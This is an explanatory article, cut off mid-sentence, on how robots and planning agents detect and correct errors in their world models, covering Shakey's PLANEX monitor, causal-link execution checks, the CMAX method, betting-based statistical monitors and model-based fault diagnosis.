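# How acting agents detect and correct errors in their world models, and what grey-box designs offer human overseers

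## What a world model is and how acting tests it

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the result of an action from the current state. Robots, game-playing programs and software agents that plan ahead all depend on one, since planning means comparing courses of action before taking any of them. The model can be a set of rules written by an engineer, a physics simulator or a neural network trained on video. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of over 400 works, found that research communities use the term in quite different senses, but it settles on the same core definition, in which the model takes a current state and an action and predicts the next state.

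No such model is right about everything, so an agent that acts on one will eventually meet an outcome the model did not predict. The agent then has to notice the mismatch, find and correct its cause, and behave sensibly in the meantime.

### Predict, act, observe, compare, revise

In *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020) had a PR2, a two-armed research robot, move an object to a goal location on the far side of a box. The best route goes over the box. The model predicts that an upward command will raise the gripper by one fixed step. After the arm carries out the command, the software compares the gripper's position, measured by sensors, with the predicted one. With a wooden block in the gripper, the two agree all the way, and the block arrives after 26 steps. With a dumbbell, the arm rises to a certain height and then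 its joints reach their torque limits, so the gripper stays where it is when the model predicts another step up.

An expectation is a prediction that the agent states before acting, in a form it can check afterwards. A discrepancy is a gap between the expectation and the observed outcome, and execution monitoring is the practice of looking for discrepancies while a plan runs. The last step of the loop is to revise something before issuing the next command, and the hard part is deciding what to revise.

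A state describes the world at one moment, usually as values for a set of variables. In the PR2 task, it is the gripper's position in three dimensions. An action is something the agent can do to change the state. The PR2 task has six, each a fixed step forwards or backwards along one dimension. A plan is a sequence of actions that should, according to the model, lead from the current state to the goal. States leave out most of the world by design. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) describes a planner that represents a location only as "kitchen", while the navigation skill it uses needs x and y coordinates.

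The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's world model is an estimate of this function, written T̂. If every action has exactly one outcome, we can write s′ = f(s, a) for the world and f̂(s, a) for the model, and a discrepancy is any case where f(s, a) ≠ f̂(s, a). Measured positions never match predictions exactly, so for continuous states Vemula and colleagues count a discrepancy only when the distance between the two outcomes exceeds a threshold. They leave smaller errors to a low-level controller that keeps the arm on its path. If the model is probabilistic, a single outcome contradicts T̂ only if T̂ gave it zero probability. Otherwise, it takes statistics to distinguish an unlikely outcome from an error in the model.

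The comparison can cover only part of the state. The game-playing agent in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) compares the true and predicted states after every action, but it plans again only if its own position, or that of a dangerous object within three squares, differs from the prediction. A larger radius would also work, but the agent would have to plan more often. In a new game, the agent first stands still for 15 time steps and watches things move, because a plan made without a confident model would run into prediction errors almost at once.

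Acting also tests a model only in the situations the agent encounters. A hundred trips with the wooden block would not show whether the model is right about the dumbbell. Vemula and colleagues include this limit in their formal set-up. They assume that the model is wrong on some set of state-action pairs, that the robot does not know this set beforehand, and that it can find a member only by executing it.

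### Four ways a model can be wrong

The dumbbell error comes from a wrong parameter. The model's physics is correct, but its value for the dumbbell's mass is too low. Entering the true mass would correct the prediction.

A missing mechanism is a regularity that no rule in the model expresses. Vemula and colleagues describe a mobile robot on a grid where some cells are icy, and a command to go left or right on ice moves the robot two cells instead of one. The robot's model is an empty grid with a single rule that each command moves the robot one cell. It contains no number that anyone could adjust to produce a slip.

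A world model can be missing a variable. *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2025) shows how compact a model can be with the rule that, while the heater runs, the next temperature depends on the current temperature and on whether the window is open. If the engineer left the window out of this model, the same recorded state and action would lead to a warm room on some days and a cold one on others. An agent with this model would have no way to see that the difference isn't random.

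Finally, an accurate model can become wrong when the world changes. Vemula and colleagues disabled the PR2's shoulder lift joint, but the robot's model still represented every configuration within the arm's joint limits as reachable.

These types of error overlap. An engineer could repair the icy grid with a new variable that marks the icy cells, a new slip rule, or both, and the dumbbell error would be a missing variable if the simulator had no way to represent an object's mass. In practice, it matters more whether any setting of the model's parameters could match the world. When none can, statisticians call the model misspecified. In system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models from measurements, *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) uses the term structural model errors for those that arise when the chosen structure is not rich enough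 to contain a true description of the system. A missing mechanism or variable is misspecification, a wrong mass is not, and a changed world can be either. More data will correct the mass but will not add ice to a model that cannot represent it. For a model with structural errors, the paper advises engineers to weight the fit towards the conditions that matter for the application and accept larger errors elsewhere.

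A surprise can also arise when the transition function is correct but the agent's estimate of the current state is wrong. For example, a robot may have an accurate rule about how unlocked doors behave, but wrongly expect a door to open because it believes the door is unlocked.

### Why nobody can finish the model

Building a better model before deployment helps, but the work has no end point. *Circumscription*, a 1980 paper by John McCarthy, gives the classic argument for why. A rule for crossing a river in a rowboat must require that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. People can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. He illustrates it with a dunce who is given a puzzle about ferrying six people across a river. The dunce objects that the boat might leak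 and, once the puzzle rules out leaks, that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's remedy was to replace the list with a default rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. The program then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If the facts imply no obstacle, such as a missing oar, the program concludes that the boat can cross and plans to row. If it then learns that the boat leaks, it withdraws that conclusion. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. McCarthy held that the default works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, but that someone at a real river would treat its conclusion only as a hypothesis.

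McCarthy thought probabilities could not do the job instead, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider bridges and sea monsters, and an agent cannot assign a probability to a possibility outside its sample space. This seems right as far as it goes. A probabilistic model handles the uncertainties its designers gave it a variable for, and the heating example had no variable for the window.

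*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that a learned model can be complete, even though nobody has to write its preconditions down. Dietterich describes the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action (a car will start only if there is no potato in the tail pipe), and the ramification problem, which is that nobody can list all its consequences. He adds that learning a complete model would take too much data. As a rough summary of learning theory, error grows with the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data, so a model of every aspect of the world would need an extremely large training set. Schoukens and Ljung add that a flexible nonlinear model fitted to data gives no information about regions where nobody took measurements. Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have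 to act without a complete and correct model.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez point out that a robot can plan with an imperfect model as long as it keeps observing and replans when an action does not have its intended effect. How much this helps depends on why the action failed.

### Replanning and model revision

Replanning means making a new plan from the observed state with the same model, while model revision changes the model's parameters or structure. Many robots rely on replanning alone. As Wertheim and Brafman describe the practice, the system plans as if each skill had one certain effect, updates its state after each action, and plans again if the observation was unexpected. This keeps planning fast because the system tracks a single state instead of a distribution over many. However, the planner does not weigh uncertain outcomes against each other and has no basis for choosing actions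 that gather information.

Replanning works well when actions fail at random. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, chose sequences of actions in a simulator called BEHAVIOR while some actions failed at random. With a failure rate of 20%, the model reached its goal in 5% of tasks without replanning and in 45% with it. With a failure rate of 5%, the figures were 50% and 65%. An action that fails one time in five will probably work on the next try, so the right response is to try again from the agent's current state.

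Replanning may not help with the dumbbell, where the arm runs out of torque in a state s. A simple planner works from the current state, the model and the goal. The model gives f̂(s, up) = one step higher, so the planner chooses a plan that begins with "up". The arm tries it and does not move: f(s, up) = s. The robot detects the discrepancy and replans from the observed state, which is still s. Because the model and the goal have not changed either, the planner returns the same plan. It will keep doing so until someone stops it, unless it has some randomness or a memory of its earlier searches, which might let it escape.

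An agent that replans can get stuck in a loop even with a correct model, if each new plan discards the progress of the last. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) describes a robot that has just driven its base into position to grasp an object, and whose next plan has it drive somewhere else first. The paper's remedy is to require every new plan to preserve some overall progress. The robot then reaches its goal with probability 1, provided its actions always have some positive chance of success. The guarantee doesn't hold when the model is wrong in a way that repetition can't fix, as with lifting the dumbbell past the torque limit, which has no chance of success.

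So something lasting has to change after the failure, though it need not be the prediction. CMAX, the method of Vemula and colleagues, leaves the dynamics model unchanged and raises the cost of any state-action pair whose outcome differed from the prediction. The new cost equals the number of states in the problem. Every other step costs at most 1, so even a route through every state would cost no more than that, and the planner will try nearly any detour first. In the dumbbell trial, the robot stopped trying to lift the dumbbell, took it behind the box and reached the goal in 36 steps. For small state spaces, the robot is proven to reach the goal within a number of steps equal to the square of the number of states, as long as some route free of known errors remains at every point.

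Vemula and colleagues argue that to correct the mass, the robot would first have to identify it as the source of the error and then estimate its true value, and that neither step is trivial. Some models also come from long offline computation that can't be repeated in the middle of a task, and some true dynamics, such as those of a human crowd, would take an unreasonable number of trials to learn. Their simulated experiment supports this for one kind of revision, learning the model's error. A gripper had to push a cube past obstacles that were absent from its model. CMAX succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 15% for a planner that tried to learn the error with a neural network and 50% for one that learned it by averaging over similar past cases. The experimenters attribute the lower rates mostly to the number of trials needed to learn the correction.

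But avoiding errors can take more steps than correcting them. On a grid that was 80% ice, CMAX needed 2,869 steps on average, while a planner that corrected its transition table as it went needed 2,185, because widespread errors leave few detours. The robot has also learned only where not to go. Its model still represents the object as light, so it will still mispredict the first lift in places it has not tried. *CMAX++* (2020), a follow-up for tasks that a robot repeats, uses experience from past executions so that performance can improve from one repetition to the next.

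Chu and colleagues reserve true model revision for systematic prediction failures that replanning within the existing model cannot resolve. They also ask that a revision persist beyond the current task and pass tests before the agent relies on it. This rule is sensible, but the agent must still judge which failures are systematic. After one failed lift, it cannot tell whether the cause was the dumbbell or a momentary slip of the motor.

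### White, grey and black boxes

Where a model's parts came from strongly affects how easily people can see what is wrong with it and revise it. In a white-box model, the structure and parameters all come from human knowledge. For the lifting arm, this would be Newton's laws with a mass that an engineer typed in. A black-box model, such as a neural network trained on recordings of earlier lifts, comes from data and has no structure that a person assigned a meaning to. A grey-box model combines parts that people specified with parts that a program learned from data. When some knowledge of the system is available, *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a standard grey-box method, which is to write down the physical equations and estimate their unknown constants from measurements.

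Schoukens and Ljung describe shades of grey from "snow-white" to "pit-black", and call a physical model with a few estimated constants "off-white". The main attraction of the lighter shades, according to *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017), is that their parameters can have physical meaning and can be related to other sources. If the estimated mass of the dumbbell is 40 grams, anyone can find the error by weighing the dumbbell, whereas the neural network has no mass parameter to check. But Schoukens and Ljung warn that deficiencies in the physical part of a model may corrupt the estimates of its physical constants. If the equations leave out friction in the joints, the fitting procedure can compensate by changing the mass, which makes the mass estimate wrong even though the model predicts the lifts in the data quite well.

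## Detecting that an outcome contradicts the model

An agent with any kind of model must decide after each action whether the outcome contradicts the prediction. The oldest method treats the prediction as a list of facts and tests whether each one is true. This works when actions have predictable effects and sensors report them reliably. When outcomes are noisy, one unexpected result is weak evidence that the model is wrong, so the agent needs a way to combine evidence over time without treating every chance result as a model error.

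### How PLANEX monitored Shakey

Researchers who built the first planning robots expected plans to go wrong. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971), Munson argued that a robot must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding if its software cannot fully model its environment. Munson worked at the Stanford Research Institute, home of Shakey, a wheeled robot with a push bar and a television camera. A program called STRIPS made Shakey's plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. STRIPS represented the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is in room R1". It described each action by its preconditions and by the statements the action adds to or deletes from that set.

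PLANEX worked out which facts the rest of the plan depended on at each point, instead of comparing the whole predicted state with the whole observed one. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) calls each such set of facts a kernel. The computation runs backwards from the goal. The last kernel contains the facts that prove the task is complete. The kernel before step i contains the preconditions of step i, plus everything in the next kernel that step i does not add. If all the facts in this kernel are true and the actions work as described, the robot can carry out the plan from step i onwards and reach the goal.

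Suppose Shakey is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from room R2. STRIPS plans two steps, going through the door into R2 and then pushing the box back through it. The last kernel requires that the box be in R1. The kernel before the push requires that Shakey and the box be in R2 and that the door connect the two rooms. The first kernel differs only in that Shakey is in R1.

Before every step, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first and carries out the step that follows the latest true kernel. If the robot fails to get through the door, only the first kernel is true, so it tries the door again. If someone has already brought the box to R1, the last kernel is true and the robot stops. If someone has moved the box to a third room, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan. It gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, because a step or two is often enough to get the robot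 back onto the original plan.

Each test required a slow search for a logical proof, and the same fact often appeared in several kernels, so the programmers arranged the facts in a triangular table. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the layout, in which each column lists the facts that one step adds and which of them remain after later steps, and each row marks the facts that the next step needs. One false entry rules out every kernel that contains it, and PLANEX never tests the same entry twice in one search. PLANEX uses the table to determine whether the plan so far has had the expected results, which part should run next, and whether that part can run in the current state.

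The 1972 version also replaced the names of particular objects with parameters, so that a retry could use different objects. In the paper's illustration, a robot plans to push a box to a window and climb on the box to close the window, but finds another box already there. PLANEX detects that this box will do and continues. The scenario is imaginary, since the real robot could not close windows.

Fikes describes a longer scenario in which the robot's world model contains three errors. The robot has to bring three boxes together. It has the wrong location for the first box, which is already next to the second; it does not know about a fifth box in its way; and it believes that a closed door is open. On its way to the first box, it bumps into the unknown one. The navigation routine backs up, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model. PLANEX finds the same kernel true as before, so it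 repeats the action, and the robot now drives around the obstacle. The robot finds nothing where it expected the first box, takes another picture and corrects the box's position. PLANEX can then prove that the first two boxes are already together, so it skips that push. At the closed door, no kernel is true, and STRIPS finds a route through two other doors.

In this scenario, the action routines detect all the errors, and PLANEX only determines how each correction affects the plan. PLANEX never changes the action descriptions, so it could get stuck in the same kind of loop on a task like lifting the PR2's dumbbell. The published algorithm doesn't limit the number of repeats.

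### Causal links and current planners

Later planners record the same dependencies as causal links. A causal link ⟨a, f, b⟩ means that action a produces a fact f that action b needs as a precondition. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, give the example of a robot in room L3 that has to pick up one object in L1 and another in L2. It plans to go to L1, prepare the first object for grasping and grasp it, then do the same in L2. Moving to L1 produces the fact that the robot is in L1, which "prepare" and "grasp" both need. Grasping an object produces a fact that the goal needs.

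After each action, the robot senses only that action's effects and the facts that appear in causal links. If another agent hands it the second object early, the fact "holding the second object" is already true, so the program deletes the link that was supposed to produce it. The grasp in L2 is then no longer needed, so the program removes it, then the preparation that served only the grasp, then the move that served only those two. This shortens the plan without a new search. The program calls the planner only if the next actions lack a precondition.

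Borrajo and Veloso compared the causal-link system with one that replanned whenever the observed state differed from the expected one. The simulated tasks involved fetching objects, questioning people and cooking. The causal-link system was faster overall, and only the replanning system ran into the time limits, in two cases. But the causal-link system's plans were often slightly longer. In the largest room task, with the lowest rate of lucky events, it executed 110 actions on average and the replanning system 103, while the original plan had 119. The set-up also favoured the causal-link system, because in the room tasks the simulator revealed five new objects after every action, which were irrelevant to the plan but could make the other system replan.

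Other current systems check effects more directly. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, write expectations into the action definitions. Each expectation pairs a state variable with the value it should have after the action. A monitoring routine compares these pairs with the observed state and records any violated precondition, unmet effect or missed deadline in the data structure for the current goal. Other routines then use the record to decide whether to repair the plan, make a new one or change the goal. Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues (2025), in *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution*, apply the approach to office work. A language model translates a request into a formal planning problem, and a conventional planner solves it using human-written action descriptions. An execution module then checks whether each action succeeds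 and replans if one fails.

Some newer robots leave the check to a general-purpose model. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, plan actions, track progress and revise decisions in response to feedback. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, can adjust a robot arm's movements from what it sees without training for the particular task. It succeeded in only 22% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks, though the specially trained policies in the same comparison did worse. Because most attempts fail, such a robot needs reliable monitoring at least as much as Shakey did.

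### What logical checks miss

A logical check can only find errors in facts that the model includes. If a robot knocks over a vase and no action description contains the word "vase", every expected effect can still be true. In the office system, the expected effect of reading a data file is that the data become available as a table. A file with last year's figures would also produce that effect.

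Checks based on causal links are narrower still, because they leave out facts that the model mentions but the current plan does not use. In the room example, the monitored facts are the robot's positions and the state of the two grasps. The objects' locations are omitted because no action in the plan produces them, although PLANEX would have included them among the facts true from the start. Ignoring irrelevant facts makes sense if the agent only has to finish its task, but less sense if the aim is to correct its model, since an unexpected change that does not affect this plan may well affect the next one.

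The timing of a check also matters. Rizzo and colleagues simulate a rescue boat that picks up tsunami survivors, and a wave can wash some of them overboard. The boat detects that people are missing only when it delivers the others to the base and the numbers do not match. It then has to search the area it last surveyed. The expectation is correct and the comparison detects the loss, but too late to show where the people fell off.

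All these checks also assume that something has already turned camera images and sensor readings into facts. Wilkins's *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (1984) explicitly assumes that new information reaches the robot planner's monitor as predicates, the logical statements that the planner uses. An unreliable camera can therefore make a correct model appear wrong or hide a model's error.

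### Why a fixed threshold eventually gives a false alarm

Logical checks suit models that predict one certain outcome for each action. If a model instead predicts that a move will fail a quarter of the time, one failure is very weak evidence of whether the model is right.

For a measured quantity, the usual test starts with the prediction residual, which is the observed value minus the predicted one. A residual of 6 millimetres might be alarming for one sensor and ordinary for another, so engineers divide it by its expected spread, the standard deviation σ:

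z = (observed − predicted) / σ

If a gripper's measured positions normally scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, an error of 6 millimetres is three standard deviations, so z = 3. The agent raises an alarm when z is too far from zero in either direction.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 3 standard deviations, the model is correct and its errors follow a normal distribution. An agent that runs the test at every step will then get a false alarm about once in 370 steps. Over 1,000 independent steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is 93%, and it approaches certainty as the run gets longer. Raising the threshold only postpones the false alarm, as long as a correct model's error still has some fixed chance of exceeding it at each step.

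A higher threshold also delays true alarms. Raising it from 3 to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one in 1.7 million steps. But if the model developed an error that shifted every outcome by one standard deviation, the agent would take about 32,000 steps on average to notice, compared with about 44 at a threshold of 3.

The test is this slow because it evaluates each residual alone and then discards it. A thousand residuals that mostly lean in the same direction are strong evidence of an error, even if none is remarkable alone. An agent could test a running total instead, but it would still have to account for checking the total after every step. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guarantee for each fixed time does not limit the chance of a false alarm at some time during the run. Dividing the permitted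 error among all the steps would limit that chance, but only with thresholds that grow stricter as the run continues.

### Betting against the model

Kurečka and colleagues use a method that collects evidence over the whole run and keeps the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen level α. It applies to models that give an uncertainty set, which is the range of outcome probabilities the model treats as possible. Many learning procedures can provide such a set. Testing whether a single estimated probability is exactly right would be pointless, because an estimate from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong. The model counts as wrong if the true probabilities fall outside the set at some point the agent can reach. The true probabilities may vary from step to step in any way within the set.

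The monitor is a program that keeps a running number called its wealth, which starts at 1. Before each outcome, the program fixes a payoff e(x) for every possible outcome x. The payoffs cannot be negative, and they must form a fair bet, which means that their average cannot exceed 1 under any distribution p in the uncertainty set U:

Σ p(x) e(x) ≤ 1 for every p in U.

When the outcome arrives, the program multiplies its wealth by the corresponding payoff. After t steps, the wealth W is the product of t payoffs. The program raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α, which is 100 times its initial wealth for α = 0.01.

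The wealth does not grow on average if the model is right, because every bet is fair under every distribution the model allows. If the model is wrong, some outcomes happen more often than it allows, and if a program puts high payoffs on those outcomes, its wealth will grow. An outcome the model rules out triggers an alarm at once, since a bet can offer an infinite payoff on an event with zero probability and still be fair. The logical checks that planners use are an extreme case, in which the model allows only one outcome.

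When the model is correct, the average wealth at any single moment is at most 1. If more than 1% of runs had a wealth of at least 100 at that moment, those runs alone would push the average above 1. So the probability of a false alarm at that moment is at most 1%.

Ville's inequality, from a 1939 thesis by the mathematician Jean Ville, extends this bound to the entire run. Suppose the program stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 100. A rule for when to stop cannot make a sequence of fair bets profitable, so the average wealth is still at most 1. Every run that reaches 100 now ends with at least 100, so if more than 1% of runs reached it, the average would exceed 1. The chance that a correct model ever triggers an alarm is therefore at most α, however long the agent runs and however often the program checks.

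This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the bets are. A program that always pays 1 satisfies it but never detects anything. Good bets are needed only for fast detection. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that betting sacrifices no speed when the uncertainty sets have flat sides, as they do when a model gives an upper and a lower limit for each probability. For any other monitor with the same guarantee, some betting monitor raises its alarm at least as early on every run that is possible under the model.

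### The windy line world

In the paper's running example, an agent on a line of cells can try to move left or right. In the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips one cell in the opposite direction. The real world also has a wind blowing to the right, which the model leaves out. The wind raises the true success rate of a move to the right to 0.95 and lowers that of a move to the left to 0.55, both outside the model's range.

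Suppose the agent always moves right. A bet that pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on a slip is fair because, even at the highest success rate the model allows, the average payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. With the wind, the average rises to 1.065.

Since the program multiplies payoffs, the growth of its wealth depends on the average logarithm of the payoff and not on the average payoff itself. With a true success rate of 0.95, the logarithm of the wealth grows by

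0.95 × ln(1.1) + 0.05 × ln(0.4) ≈ 0.045 per move.

An alarm at α = 0.01 requires the wealth to reach 100, and ln(100) is about 4.6, so the alarm takes about 103 moves. An alarm at α = 0.05 takes about 67. Allowing one-fifth as many false alarms therefore delays the alarm by only about 36 moves, a much better tradeoff than raising the threshold for single residuals.

If success really had a probability of 0.85, the same bet would lose about 0.056 in log wealth per move. A slip wipes out the gains of nearly ten successes. The wealth recovers when slips come once in 20 moves, as they do with the wind, but shrinks towards zero without it, because slips then come at least once in seven moves.

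A greedier bet can do worse. Suppose a program uses a bet that pays 1/0.85, or about 1.18, on success and nothing on a slip. This bet is also fair, and its average payoff with the wind is 1.12, higher than the first bet's 1.065. But a single slip reduces the wealth to zero, and no later payoff can restore it.

The best bet depends on the true probabilities. Given a suspected distribution q, the program can find the closest distribution p in the uncertainty set and place a bet that pays q(x)/p(x) on each outcome x. The closest distribution is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. For a suspected success rate of 0.95, the closest allowed rate is 0.85. This bet pays about 1.12 on a success and 0.33 on a slip, and the alarm at α = 0.01 comes after about 91 moves instead of 103. If q lies inside the set, p equals q, so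 every payoff is 1 and the program neither gains nor loses.

Small errors take much longer to detect. If the true success rate were 0.88, just above the allowed range, the best bet would need about 1,230 moves to reach 100. The bet that pays 1.1 and 0.4 would be unlikely ever to reach 100, because its wealth grows only if the success rate exceeds about 0.906. Widening the uncertainty set also slows detection. If the model allowed success rates of up to 0.9, the best bet against a true rate of 0.95 would take about 276 moves. A designer can widen the set to ignore harmless errors, but the agent will then also be slower to notice harmful ones.

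Detection is also delayed when the model is accurate at first and the world changes later. Suppose success has a probability of 0.85 for the first 1,000 moves and the wind then starts. A program that had been making the 1.1 and 0.4 bet would have lost almost all its wealth by then, and it would need about 1,365 moves to raise the alarm. Kurečka and colleagues note that any betting monitor can be turned into an "e-detector", a related method for finding a change at an unknown time. An agent that operates for months would probably need something like this, since the change is likely to come after many ordinary steps.

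### What the monitor should look at

In practice, nobody knows the wind in advance, so the program must learn which bets pay. How fast it learns depends on what information it can base its bets on.

One existing design keeps a separate estimate for every transition, meaning each combination of a cell, an action and a next cell. With enough data, it can learn any pattern, but it must learn the same wind separately in each cell. Another design scores each outcome by how well the model predicted it and pools the scores from all cells. This leaves very little to learn, but the scores don't record which outcome was a move to the right.

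Kurečka and colleagues propose bets that depend on features of the transition, such as the coordinates of the cell where the agent lands. With such a feature, the program can learn once that outcomes to the right are more common than predicted, and apply that everywhere. Their program draws 300 settings of the betting rule at random before the run starts. Each setting accumulates its own wealth, and the alarm depends on their average wealth. Averaging fair bets gives another fair bet, so the limit on false alarms still applies. The settings that have accumulated the most wealth have the most influence on the average, so the averaging is a form of learning.

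The paper proves that the log wealth of an idealised version, which averages over infinitely many settings, falls behind that of the best single setting by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the best setting is detecting a real error, its log wealth grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the shortfall becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it. The proof does not cover the version with 300 settings used in the experiments.

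On a line of 13 cells, with α = 0.05 and an agent that chose "left" 90% of the time, the average times to an alarm were as follows.

| What the bets can use | Steps with the best fixed bet | Steps when the program learns the bet |
|---|---|---|
| The true wind, known in advance | 130 | – |
| Coordinates | 175 | 350 |
| A pooled prediction score | 650 | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for each transition | – | 2,100 |

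The pooled score detects the error faster than the separate estimates here, but only because of how the agent behaves. The model's central estimate is that a quarter of all moves will slip. With the wind, 45% of moves to the left slip, but only 5% of moves to the right. An agent that goes left 90% of the time slips in 41% of its moves, far more than predicted. An agent that chooses left and right equally often slips in (45% + 5%)/2 = 25% of its moves, exactly as predicted. Its model is wrong for both actions in every cell, but the errors cancel in the pooled score. A monitor that uses only this score could not detect the error with any amount of data, while one that distinguished left from right could find it quickly.

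The monitor can find only the errors that its features can express, which is the statistical counterpart of the problem with logical checks. Coordinates work in the line world because someone chose them with a steady wind in mind. If the wind blew right in one half of the line and left in the other, a bet that favoured the same direction everywhere would win in one half and lose in the other. The slow monitor with separate estimates would eventually find the error.

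### How well betting monitors work in experiments

Kurečka and colleagues tested the monitors on 925 combinations of an environment, an error and a type of model. Of the 23 environments, 18 were standard test problems for verification software, such as communication protocols and a simulated die, and five were windy grids. In the standard problems, the researchers introduced errors by altering the model's probabilities in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest with the smallest or adding random noise. In the grids, the error was that the model left out the wind. For each combination, the researchers applied every monitor to the same 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with α = 0.05.

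In each of the 148 combinations where the model was either exactly right or wide enough to include the truth, false alarms occurred in fewer than 5% of the runs, which is within the guarantee.

The experimenters compared the monitors on 210,221 runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities had raised an alarm. The new monitor, using only the model's predicted probabilities as features, missed 5.0% of these runs. The score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the monitor with separate estimates missed 21.5%. The monitors differed less in speed. The new monitor was faster than the score-based one in 35.3% of runs and slower in 11.6%, and faster than the one with separate estimates in 20.4% and slower in 12.0%. Most of the remaining runs were ties, perhaps because many of the artificial errors were large enough for any method to find quickly.

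The monitors differed more on the windy grids, where the version with coordinates detected nearly twice as many runs as the version without them, 3 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the monitor with separate estimates. It was also more than ten times faster than the monitor with separate estimates in over 70% of the runs that both detected. Most of this advantage comes from the coordinates, which suit a wind that blows the same way everywhere. The result shows that a good feature can help a lot, but not how often designers will find one for errors they have not anticipated.

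The method is fast enough to run alongside an agent. Even in the slowest environment, where a state could have 125 successors, the new monitor took an average of 6.5 milliseconds per step. Applying it to a physical robot would be harder. The theory requires a finite number of possible observations, so someone would have to divide continuous measurements such as a gripper's position into categories. All the experiments were simulations with accurate observations. Kurečka and colleagues suggest that the method could also monitor learned neural world models such as Dreamer, whose internal states are partly discrete, but they have not tested this.

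An alarm from a betting monitor is also less specific than a failed precondition. PLANEX could identify a particular false statement, such as that a door was open. A betting monitor multiplies the evidence from hundreds of steps into one number. When that number reaches 1/α, the agent knows only that the true probabilities at one or more steps were very probably outside the range its model allowed.

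## Finding the cause of an unexpected outcome

A robot closes its gripper on a box and raises its arm, but its camera shows the box still on the table. The robot has to work out why the lift failed, or seems to have failed. There are at least six possible causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | In this example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The grip slipped, as it sometimes does | Try again |
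| Faulty sensor | The box is in the gripper, but the camera image is out of date | Check with another sensor |
| Badly executed action | A worn motor closed the gripper too weakly | Repair the gripper or use the other arm |
| Outside event | A person pulled the box out of the gripper | Update the state, and find out whether it will happen again |
| Wrong belief about the state | The box was further to the left than the robot believed | Locate the box again and replan |
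| Wrong model | The model's value for the box's mass is too low | Revise the model |

The wrong response can do more harm than no response. If the motor is worn, trying again may wear it further. If the camera is faulty and the robot revises its model, it replaces a correct prediction with a wrong one, and the error will remain after someone has fixed the camera. Chu and colleagues recommend waiting for systematic failures before revising the model. This helps to rule out chance, but worn motors and misaligned cameras also cause systematic failures.

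Several causes can also act together. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary robot that approaches a partly hidden obstacle. Its internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path. A delay in carrying out the next command then leaves too little time to stop. An engineer who found only one of these errors would leave the other in place.

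Some agents hardly try to distinguish the causes. In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues adapted a planning agent called HYDRA to simulated air missions. After each mission, the agent measures how far the final state is from the one its model predicted. It treats a small distance as noise, but if the distance exceeds a threshold, it assumes the world has changed and starts to repair the model. A badly faulty sensor could also push the distance over the threshold, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that measurement errors and real changes are hard to tell apart in their simulator.

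### Conflict sets and diagnoses

Model-based diagnosis is a more careful method, developed largely for troubleshooting electronic circuits. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts with a description of how a system should work and an observation that contradicts it, and needs no list of typical faults and their symptoms. Each rule in the description allows for exceptions. For example, if a component is an adder and is not abnormal, its output is the sum of its inputs. Reiter borrowed the "abnormal" condition from McCarthy, whose default rule about the rowing boat also holds unless something prevents it. The method first assumes that every component is normal, and when this contradicts the observation, it withdraws as few of these assumptions as it can.

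A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observations, where "minimal" means that no component can be left out. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set.

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) uses a circuit whose upper half has three components. Multiplier M1 computes 3 × 2 and multiplier M2 computes 2 × 3. Adder A1 adds the results and should output 12, but it outputs 10. The prediction of 12 depends on all three components, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set. A fault in any one of them would explain the output, which gives three diagnoses.

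Measuring the output of M1, which should be 6, narrows these down:

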